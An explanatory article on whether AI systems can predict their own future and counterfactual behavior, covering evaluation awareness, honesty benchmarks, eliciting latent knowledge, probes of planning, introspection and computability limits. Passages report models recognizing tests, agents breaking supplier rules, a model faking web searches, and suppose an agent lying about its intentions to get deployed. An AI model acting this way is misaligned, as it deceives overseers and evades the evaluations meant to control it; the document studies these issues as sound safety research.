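# The cost and limits of an AI system predicting its own future and counterfactual behavior

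## Kinds of question about a system's own behavior

Self-prediction is any statement by an AI system about what it will do, or what it would do in a situation it has not encountered. Examples include a chatbot telling its developer that it would never help with a forgery, and a trading program reporting a 5 percent chance that it will sell tomorrow. These statements matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as writing text, because their future behavior includes making payments, sending emails and changing other people's files. Even an honest system can answer poorly, sometimes because the answer does not exist inside the system until it works through the situation, which can take as much computation as acting.

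### Why developers ask

Developers mostly learn how a system behaves by putting it in a situation, often an invented one, and watching what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use. Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. When tests don't cover a situation, developers may ask the model what it would do.

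Models also recognize tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behavior came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of the records from real conversations. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in real use than it does in tests.

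Simulations can also miss a failure simply because it is rare. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, an example Williams and colleagues use, a simulation of 1 million conversations has a little under a 10 percent chance of showing it even once. Some situations are impossible to stage safely. During one task, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside systems, and rebuilding all of those systems for a test may be infeasible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the leaks and damage the test is meant to predict.

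Asking a system to predict its own behavior takes one question, and researchers already do it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model predicts its own behavior, and a second model selects from the answer the prediction that would most shape an auditor's hypothesis.

### How a language model comes to act

A company might connect a language model to its email and ordering system and use it as a purchasing agent, with a rule that it can buy only from approved suppliers. Someone at the company could then ask the agent whether it would accept if an unapproved supplier emailed to offer 40 percent off a large order of printer toner, provided the agent kept the offer secret. The agent has not received any such email when it is asked.

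The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of its network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*). Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. The model gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

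Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Each token of reasoning becomes input to the next forward pass, so an unlikely phrase sampled early on ("the rule surely has exceptions") can lead the agent to place a different order. The order is also made of tokens, in a format that the company's software executes. The supplier's reply becomes part of the text, and the process continues. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and observations that follows from one starting situation.

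Behind all the trajectories stands the policy: the rule, held in the network's weights (the numbers that training has set), that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. If the agent reasons first, this probability adds up over every chain of thought $c$ it might have written:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c P(c \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, c)$$

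The weights don't store these values. Getting one requires running the weights on the situation, and a single run samples only one term of the sum.

### One situation, many situations, any situation

A single-case question, such as "Would you accept this email, with this budget and these instructions?", concerns one fully described situation. Its true answer is the probability $\pi(\text{accept} \mid s)$.

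*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment much like the example. Twelve models each played a procurement bot told to watch costs, and their prompts included an environmental regulation that favored certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers made each request 25 times. When the prompt phrased the regulation as a command, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt also mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it did so 34 percent of the time. The correct prediction for that second prompt is "I would comply about one time in three," rather than a flat yes or no, and 25 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. The question must also describe the prompt completely, because leaving out the sentence about the fine would change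 the correct answer.

A rate question asks how often the agent would break the rule across a range of situations. The true answer averages the single cases, weighting each by how often it arises:

$$R = \sum_s D(s)\, \pi(\text{break} \mid s)$$

Here $D(s)$ is the share of situations that are of type $s$. The question "how often would you do this?" has no answer without some $D$, and people who ask it rarely specify one. Okamoto and colleagues tested three phrasings of the regulation at four levels of enforcement. Compliance across all twelve combinations ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. These figures weight the combinations about equally. A company that phrases all its rules as commands would see higher compliance from most of the same models.

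An existence question asks whether there is any situation in which the agent would break the rule. Sampling gives almost every sequence of tokens some minute probability, so the question is useful only with a threshold, such as whether $\pi(\text{break} \mid s)$ exceeds 1 percent for some $s$. One bad case is enough to answer yes, but answering no by testing requires covering every situation. In the procurement study, every model failed somewhere. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied in every run when the regulation was phrased as a command, with or without the small fine. When the phrasing was softer, the fine was the same and an employee pleaded a deadline, its compliance dropped to 9 percent. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that no bad case exists, and an auditor worried about a single disastrous purchase needs to know whether one does.

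### Actual futures, hypothetical ones, and reasons

"Will you break the rule this quarter?" is a question about the actual future. The answer depends on which offers arrive and what the agent's policy does with them, so an agent with perfect knowledge of its own policy could still get it wrong by misjudging suppliers. A counterfactual question, such as "If a supplier offered you 40 percent off in secret, would you accept?", specifies the offer, so the answer depends only on the policy. That answer may never be checked, because if no supplier makes the offer, someone would have to stage it.

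Staging a situation can mislead because the policy may respond to details the stagers overlooked. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute errors of this size mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less to changes in what users asked.

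Questions about why a system acted differ from questions about what it did. The order log shows whether the agent bought from the forbidden supplier. Explaining why it did so requires describing the process that produced the order, and a fluent answer may have no connection with that process. Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Gemini's description fails both conditions and reads like an imitation of how human writers talk.

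The procurement bots also gave reasons. Of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, 96 percent came with text that mentioned the regulation, while the rest justified the purchase on price, quality or delivery alone. The experiment is better evidence of what influenced the bots than the text they wrote. Adding the sentence about a fine reduced Gemini's compliance by two thirds, so the sentence made a difference whatever the bot wrote afterwards. Part of a question about reasons can often be recast this way, as a pair of counterfactual questions about actions, such as whether the agent would have accepted at 40 percent off and whether it would have accepted at 5 percent off.

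### Sincerity and accuracy

Suppose the agent answers that it would refuse the secret discount. Whether it believes this is a separate question from whether it is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a model's statement, its belief and the truth. A model lies when its statement departs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. It is inaccurate when its belief departs from the truth. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

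The purchasing agent may sincerely expect to refuse and then accept when the email comes. It may also expect to accept but say it would refuse so that the company will deploy it. If one sampled sentence then changes the course of its reasoning and it refuses, its insincere answer turns out to be correct. Or the agent may answer "I would refuse" merely because AI assistants generally give that answer, and happen to be right. That answer is accurate and isn't a lie, but the agent would have given it even if its policy had been to accept.

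Judging whether a model is sincere requires establishing what it believes. Ren and colleagues ask about the same proposition three times without pressuring the model to lie, add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" when the answers conflict. An agent that gave conflicting answers about the secret discount would be recorded as having no belief, so nothing it said about it could count as a lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. This seems a real possibility for questions about choices the system has never faced.

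### Honest answers under uncertainty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. By that standard, an agent that thinks it has a 55 percent chance of refusing is honest when it says "I would refuse". The company would rather know about the 45 percent chance that the agent would not refuse, which the agent could convey by giving a probability.

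A set of stated probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. Suppose the agent considers 200 different offers, and gives a 10 percent chance of breaking the rule for 100 of them and a 60 percent chance for the other 100. The company then stages all 200. If the agent breaks the rule in 11 of the first group and 58 of the second, it is well calibrated. If it breaks the rule in 35 of the first group, its estimate for that group was too low. Calibration alone does not make an answer useful. In the well-calibrated case, the agent broke the rule 69 times in 200, so it could have said "about 35 percent" every time and been just as well calibrated, without indicating which offers were riskier.

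A probability can also express either randomness in an agent's behavior or the agent's uncertainty about what it would do. Gemini's 34 percent compliance came from random sampling, so even with perfect self-knowledge, its prediction would have been 34 percent. Another agent might give the same figure because it has little idea what it would do. If it has no basis for any figure, the honest answer is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues explain that models give this answer too rarely because most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. The same training pressure may contribute to flat claims such as "I would never do that".

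### Getting a model to report what it knows

Training a model to be honest is hard even when it already represents the relevant facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in order to predict the picture. The developers train a "reporter" to answer questions from this internal knowledge, using cases where humans are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI knows would get all of these cases right, but so would one that works out what a human would believe after watching the video. The second reporter would still call the diamond safe when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

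Friedl and colleagues proved more generally that if the evaluator grading the answers would err in some situation outside training, feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when every grade in training is correct. However, in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used a mix of training and prompting to raise models' average honesty in five test settings from 27 to 65 percent. They note that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer, for example when a model has private knowledge of its own goals and plans.

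Honesty seems to take little extra computation for a capable system that is willing to be honest, because the system already holds the facts it is asked to report. Christiano and colleagues argue that in the diamond case, the honest reporter can "look up" the answer by reusing the predictor's inference, while the reporter that imitates a human has to work out the human's view afresh. They hoped that a penalty on computation might therefore favor honesty, though they also described cases in which translating the predictor's knowledge into an answer takes a lot of computation. Friedl and colleagues add that an agent can always be honest, even when it can't be truthful, because honesty requires only its best guess.

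Both arguments were made for questions about the outside world. The predictor had to work out where the diamond was to do its job. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, which leaves out the computation needed to work out an answer. The purchasing agent has not needed to work out what it would do about a secret offer that nobody has made.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest, based on their own experiments, that the difference might lie in what a single forward pass represents. The forward pass that produces a response to a single prompt represents the properties of that response, so training could attach a report to them. No single forward pass represents a rate across many contexts, which exists only as the policy in the weights. An agent that reasons at length may be unable to look up the answer even for a single case. If it decides at the end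 of a long chain of thought, the forward passes that settle the decision have not run when the question is asked. The agent can then spend the compute to run them, guess, or admit that it does not know.

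## Reporting a plan already formed and predicting a choice not yet made

Suppose the purchasing agent has compared three offers and settled on the second when someone asks what it is about to order. It should be able to answer without comparing the offers again. The argument that reporting a plan takes little extra computation generalizes from cases like this. An agent that plans ahead represents its plan internally, because the plan has to guide its next steps. To report the plan honestly, the agent only has to translate that representation into words.

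Such a report is a readout, meaning a report of something the system has already computed and represents internally. The total cost of the answer is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{plan}} + C_{\text{words}}$$

A sentence of twenty tokens takes about twenty forward passes, so $C_{\text{words}}$ is small. $C_{\text{plan}}$ can run to thousands of forward passes if the agent reasons at length. If the agent formed the plan before the question arrived, it has already done that computation. Otherwise it has to form the plan first, and answering takes about as much computation as deciding.

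### Rhymes planned a line ahead

Researchers can look for a plan in a model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes during a forward pass. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts that activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both patterns and added one for "green", the model's likely final word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the pattern for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found such patterns in only about half of the poems they studied,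 either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

The interventions matter because a model's later output can be predictable without any plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The paper counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to write earlier words that prepare for it. Claude's rhyming meets both conditions, since changing the planned word also changed the words before it.

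Hanna and Ameisen looked for much shorter plans in Qwen-3, a family of open models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and it did worse on them when the researchers suppressed internal patterns such as the one for "accountant". When writing couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

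Planning a whole line ahead seems to require a large model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) detected information about the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. In small models, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, rather than a refutation of it.

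Anthropic has since found the same kind of plan in a larger model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that converts activations into readable text. In the example on Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* page, the decoded text shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Anthropic's researchers also changed the model's output in specific examples by editing the decoded explanations, which is evidence that the explanations captured something the model was using.

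The first premise therefore holds for at least some large models over a line of verse, which is six or eight words. But an agent may reason for hundreds or thousands of tokens before it places an order.

### Decoding an answer before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early in a model's reasoning its final answer can be predicted. They gave two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, four-option multiple-choice questions and tried three ways of predicting the answer from partial reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once. They also had a second model read the reasoning so far and say whether it pointed to an answer.

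On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the reader could tell what the answer would be. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. In one of these, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually during the reasoning.

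Boppana and colleagues also measured how much of a model's reasoning a probe could replace. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, an 80 percent threshold also kept 97 percent of the accuracy but saved only 50 percent of the tokens, so the model still had to do about half of its reasoning before the probe could replace the rest.

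*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied choices of action, which are closer to a purchasing agent's decisions. An agent run by the model gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze described in text, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. During the first tenth of the reasoning, the agent gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make, and this rose to 0.92 by the final quarter.

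The agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning (the median was 49 percent). When the agent also wrote down a clear decision, its preference had usually settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A readout taken once the preference had settled would have correctly predicted the decision before the agent wrote it down. But the preferred move changed six times on average before settling, so an agent asked near the beginning could sincerely report its current preference and still be wrong about what it would do.

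A successful probe does not always show that the model has decided on an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a model about to write a candidate's name has to represent that name, whether or not it will choose that candidate. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and probed the model just before its reasoning first mentioned a wrong one. A probe trained to identify the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6 percent of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, when chance was 18.6 percent. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer and 85.7 percent one token before.

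This does not overturn the result on recall questions. When Han and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with a probe that could use all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Because they changed the model, task and probe together, they could not tell which change reversed the result. In the maze, the rise from 0.35 to 0.92 was almost the same when Okcu and colleagues counted only points before the reasoning first mentioned choosing a move, so the agent was not just repeating a move it had already named.

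*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests more directly whether a half-finished chain of thought contains a usable answer. It copies activations from the middle of a model's reasoning into a run where the same model has to answer immediately. This recovered the answer for 17 percent of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Some points in the reasoning carry an answer that the model can use at once, but this method did not find one at most points.

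### Putting a plan into words

The second premise is that a report only translates what the system represents. Researchers can train a probe on many examples to do this translation from outside the model, but a model asked about its own plan has to do it itself.

Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that ordinary training does not prepare models for this, because they never observe their internal states during training. Some models, for example, send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Such a model has had no chance to learn which expert handled the word "cat", although the choice took place inside it. Geiping trained several models to answer such questions, using correct answers taken from their forward passes. They learned to name the chosen expert and to report various facts about their own next-token predictions, but they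 did not learn to report what share of the weight the leading expert had received.

A model may therefore need to learn the skill of translation. Once it has, each report takes only a few tokens, consistent with the argument that reading out a plan takes little computation. But training a model to report plans would be harder, because a plan has no exact record like an expert's number to check the report against. The later action can sometimes serve as a check, if the agent does not change its plan in between.

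Some models can report internal states without training of this kind, though not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a concept's activation pattern to a model as it processed text and asked the model whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best settings.

Lindsey also tested Claude's reports of its intentions. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations preceding the word, Claude said it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a readout of an intention should. But the intention came from Lindsey, so the experiment also shows that a model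 can sincerely claim a plan it never formed.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the text an outside translator decodes from Claude's activations can also contain false claims, and that it depends on the network layer examined. Even an accurate report of what an agent represents may not predict what it does. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

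### When there is no plan to read

Even a perfectly translated readout can contain only what the system has already worked out. When asked on Monday which supplier it will choose on Friday, the purchasing agent may not have compared any offers yet. In a small example from Han and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles after reasoning, but a probe applied just before the reasoning began identified the final answer only 17.8 percent of the time, which is about chance. Han and colleagues stress that a failed probe cannot prove that the information was absent, but the simplest explanation is that the model had not yet worked out the answer.

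Plans also leave steps to be decided later. The agent's whole plan might be "get three quotes and take the cheapest from an approved supplier". Even a perfect readout of this plan would not identify the supplier, because the quotes have not arrived. It also would not show what the agent will do if none of the three suppliers is approved. Similarly, Claude's rhyming plan contained candidates for the last word, but the model still had to compose the rest of the line.

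Predicting the response to the secret 40 percent discount is harder still, because the agent has no plan for it. Asking about the offer starts a new computation, and the forward passes that process the question may produce a leaning one way or the other. But they process a question about an email instead of the email itself, and a fixed number of forward passes cannot in general match a long chain of reasoning. The argument that reading out an existing plan takes little computation therefore doesn't establish that the agent can answer "What would you do if this happened?" as easily as "What are you about to do?"

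### Stored and procedural self-knowledge

Questions about how often a system would do something raise a further difficulty, because no single plan contains the answer. Blandfort and Pawar propose that a rate exists only as the policy in the weights. Similarly, a calculator can multiply any two three-digit numbers, but it doesn't store how often the product ends in 4. To find out, someone has to run the multiplications and count, or find a shortcut by reasoning about arithmetic.

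Similarly, the purchasing agent has procedural knowledge of its compliance, because it can produce a decision when given an offer. It could also have stored knowledge, such as the sentence "I follow the supplier rule 90 percent of the time", learned from a record of its past orders. The agent could recall this sentence with little computation, as it would the capital of France. But the figure would describe the policy that produced the record, and would stay the same even if further training changed the policy.

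Blandfort and Pawar base the proposal on an experiment in which they trained four models on records of the models' own measured behavior. Some training examples gave the rate of a behavior under one condition, such as how often the model abandoned correct answers on one subject when a user pushed back. Models trained on these rates got better at stating rates from a description of the condition, but no better when they also saw the exact test questions. Training on examples of responses to single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

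The proposal would explain the pattern. If it is right, training on single prompts can connect a report to something the forward pass already represents, while training on rates can only add stored facts, which help little outside the cases they cover, because the forward pass has no such representation of rates. But training often transfers poorly for other reasons, such as too few or too similar examples, so the experiment doesn't establish the proposal, though it is consistent with it. Blandfort and Pawar leave open whether some form of access to activations could support broader self-description.

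### Predicting a conclusion without writing out the reasoning

A model may still have some information about a response before producing it. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of tests to measure this. Two of its four tasks concern future output. In the other two, a model has to identify the prompt behind a text it wrote, or guess a secret word from its own clues.

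In the first prediction task, the model is given a prompt, usually for a piece of creative writing, and must predict the word at position $K$ of its normal answer. It could do this easily by writing out the answer and counting, so the instructions forbid step-by-step thinking and require it to output only the predicted word, in a fixed format. The prediction must match the real word exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. The instructions prevent only written-out simulation, so the network can still do any computation that fits within the few forward passes that produce the prediction.

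Across ten models and 200 prompts, scores ranged from 38.2 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored 55.8 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 42.6 percent. These scores are more impressive if $K$ is large, because many answers open with a common word such as "The" and the tenth word is usually much harder to guess. The main text says $K$ ranges from 1 to 10, but the appendix says 1 to 3. If the appendix is right, the scores show that the models can predict something about how an answer begins, but reveal little about whether they can predict the rest.

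Naphade and colleagues also explored how models might acquire this ability. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce arbitrary labels as the first or second word after particular prompts. Although the training included no questions about the model itself, the model became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" It apparently reused the link between prompt and label that it had learned in training, which would let it predict the start of an answer without simulating all of it.

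The second prediction task asks for the outcome of a long chain of thought. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most about what to do. For each dilemma they collected three sets of probabilities:

- $p$, the average probabilities the model gave after reasoning step by step, over ten runs
- $p^*$, the probabilities it gave when told to answer immediately
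- $p'$, the probabilities it gave when told not to solve the dilemma but to predict what a future version of itself would conclude after reasoning

They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction $q$ is from the actual probabilities $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model favors option A with probability 0.8 after reasoning. An immediate answer that gives A a probability of 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and a self-prediction of 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.03.

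For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the self-predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behavior even when that behavior differs from its immediate response. The result suggests that some information about the eventual choice is available without the written reasoning, but it does not show that the model had already made the choice. The predicted probabilities can also still be far off for particular dilemmas.

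The difference between the prompts could also explain this without any self-knowledge. The immediate prompt asks only for probabilities, while the self-prediction prompt describes a detailed, step-by-step process and tells the model to consider its own biases. Mentioning careful reasoning may lead the model to consider the dilemma more broadly, and so to give an answer closer to the one it would reach by reasoning.

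Naphade and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation when they compared the two prompts in Qwen3-32B, whose activations they could inspect. Under the self-prediction prompt, the network spread its attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the text) more widely. Copying this pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9 percent of the shift between the two answers in the case they examined. They conjecture that wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would.

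Greater caution could also produce part of the effect, because a prompt that makes a model less certain can improve its score without helping it predict its choice. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning but 0.99 when answering immediately, the divergence is about 0.43. Changing the immediate answer to 0.5 would reduce the divergence to 0.19, even though 0.5 doesn't indicate which option the model would prefer.

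A control prompt that doesn't mention the model's future self could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the model how a careful person would decide after long thought, or tell it to weigh every consideration and answer immediately. If those answers matched GPT-5.2's reasoned choices just as closely, that would show the model can anticipate where reasoning about a dilemma leads without drawing on anything specific to itself.

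## Why no general method predicts every decision faster than it is made

No program can predict every decision of every AI agent before the agent makes it, though a company that runs many agents might want one that could. For recall questions, probes could often read a model's answer before the model had reasoned, but that doesn't extend to all decisions. The proof adapts the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 argument about programs that never stop.

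### The halting problem

A program that counts up from zero until it reaches 100 will finish, but one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number will run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that determines in finite time, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that there is no such method.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a short version of the proof for agents. Suppose a program $A$ can predict, in finite time, whether any agent will choose 0 or 1 on any input. An agent is itself a program, so its code can serve as an input. Someone could then write an agent $R$ that does three things:

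1. It takes the code of some agent $p$ as its input.
2. It runs $A$ to find out what $p$ would choose if $p$ were given its own code.
3. It chooses the opposite.

When $R$ is given its own code, it chooses 1 if $A$ predicts that it will choose 0, and 0 if $A$ predicts 1. Either prediction is wrong, so $A$ can't be right about every agent. $A$ can avoid an error here only by running forever without answering.

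This proof assumes that programs can run without a time limit. The purchasing agent probably has a deadline, and if it hasn't placed an order by 5 p.m., the company can count that as a decision not to buy. Anyone can predict such an agent correctly by running a copy until the deadline. The remaining question is whether some method could always do it faster.

### Deciders with a time limit

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) answers this with a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965. They used it to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

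Lloyd considers "deciders", which are programs that answer yes-or-no questions. Deciders and questions are both strings of bits, so they can be numbered. Each decider $d$ has a limited number of steps to answer question $k$. The limit $T$ grows with the combined length of the two strings, $|d| + |k|$, and silence counts as a no. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the decision is

$$d_T(k) = \begin{cases} d(k) & \text{if } d \text{ answers within } T(|d|+|k|) \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

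All these decisions fit into an endless table with one row for each decider and one column for each question. Its top left corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |

A general predictor is a program that takes a decider's number and a question's number and finds the right entry. One such program simply runs the decider until the time limit. Lloyd asks whether a predictor can always find the entry within that limit.

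The diagonal of the table, in bold, reads yes, no, yes, no. Flipping each answer gives no, yes, no, yes, which doesn't match any of the rows. Decider 4 comes closest, agreeing on the first three questions but differing on the fourth. However far the table extends, the flipped sequence differs from row 57 at question 57, from row 58 at question 58, and so on. Since the table has a row for every program, no program can produce the flipped sequence within the time limit.

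A fast predictor would make it easy to write one. Let $f(d,k)$ be the table entry that the predictor finds. A program $g$ could take any question $k$, use the predictor to look up $f(k,k)$, and give the opposite answer. If the predictor always finished within the limit, so would $g$, and $g$ would have a row in the table. Suppose it is decider 57. When $g$ gets question 57, the predictor finds the answer that decider 57 gives to question 57, which is $g$'s own answer, and $g$ then gives the opposite. In symbols,

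$$g(57) = \text{NOT } f(57,57) = \text{NOT } g(57)$$

No answer satisfies this, so the fast predictor can't exist.

A slow predictor causes no contradiction. When $g$ receives the question about itself, it starts the predictor but runs out of time before the predictor finishes. Giving no answer counts as a "no", so the predictor is correct when it eventually outputs "no", but by then the decision has already been made.

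Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take longer to predict a decision than the decider takes to make it. His sketch leaves out the few steps $g$ needs to copy the number and flip the answer. With those steps included, the argument still rules out any predictor that always beats the limit by more than those few steps. He also applies the argument to deciders that can answer questions about themselves, and finds that they can't answer all such questions within the limit either.

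### Some decisions by some deciders

The theorem shows that every general predictor is slow on at least one decider and one question. The proof builds that decider out of the predictor itself, so another predictor might handle the same decider quickly and be slow on a different one. Lloyd adds that some deciders are predictable all the time and that all deciders are predictable some of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular agent, such as the purchasing agent, is hard to predict.

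The theorem also concerns predictors that are never wrong. Lloyd notes that when a predictor may make mistakes, a version of Turing's argument shows that any given method must still fail some of the time, but better methods can fail less and less often. The proof does not rule out a fast predictor that correctly predicts an agent's decisions on 99.9 percent of the offers it receives, and a company using the agent might be satisfied with that.

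Elsewhere in the paper, Lloyd makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much computation as we do "on average". This doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions and takes a million steps over each. Suppose also that a predictor needs two million steps for one of those decisions and 10,000 for each of the others. The predictor is slower than the agent in one case, as the theorem requires, but it averages about 10,002 steps, or about 1 percent of the agent's average. To defend his claim, Lloyd would have to specify how often each decision comes up and show that the hard-to-predict ones are common. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, summarize his result as showing that prediction "typically" takes longer than deciding, which the proof doesn't establish either.

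### Regular agents, stored answers and coarse questions

Many agents are easy to predict because their behavior is regular. Lloyd gives himself as an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife always knew what he would order. The purchasing agent might likewise write 5,000 tokens of reasoning about every order and always choose the cheapest approved supplier. A spreadsheet could then predict its choices almost instantly.

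Lloyd adds that there is no way to determine in advance which decisions are predictable. This is true of a general method that must classify every decision, but a person can often find a regularity in a particular program and sometimes prove that it holds. A thermostat, another of Lloyd's examples, has only two internal states, and anyone who knows its setting and the temperature can predict whether it will turn on the furnace.

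Another way to predict quickly is to do the computation beforehand. The company could run its agent overnight on 10,000 likely offers and save the decisions. The next day, it could predict the agent's response to any of those offers by looking it up.

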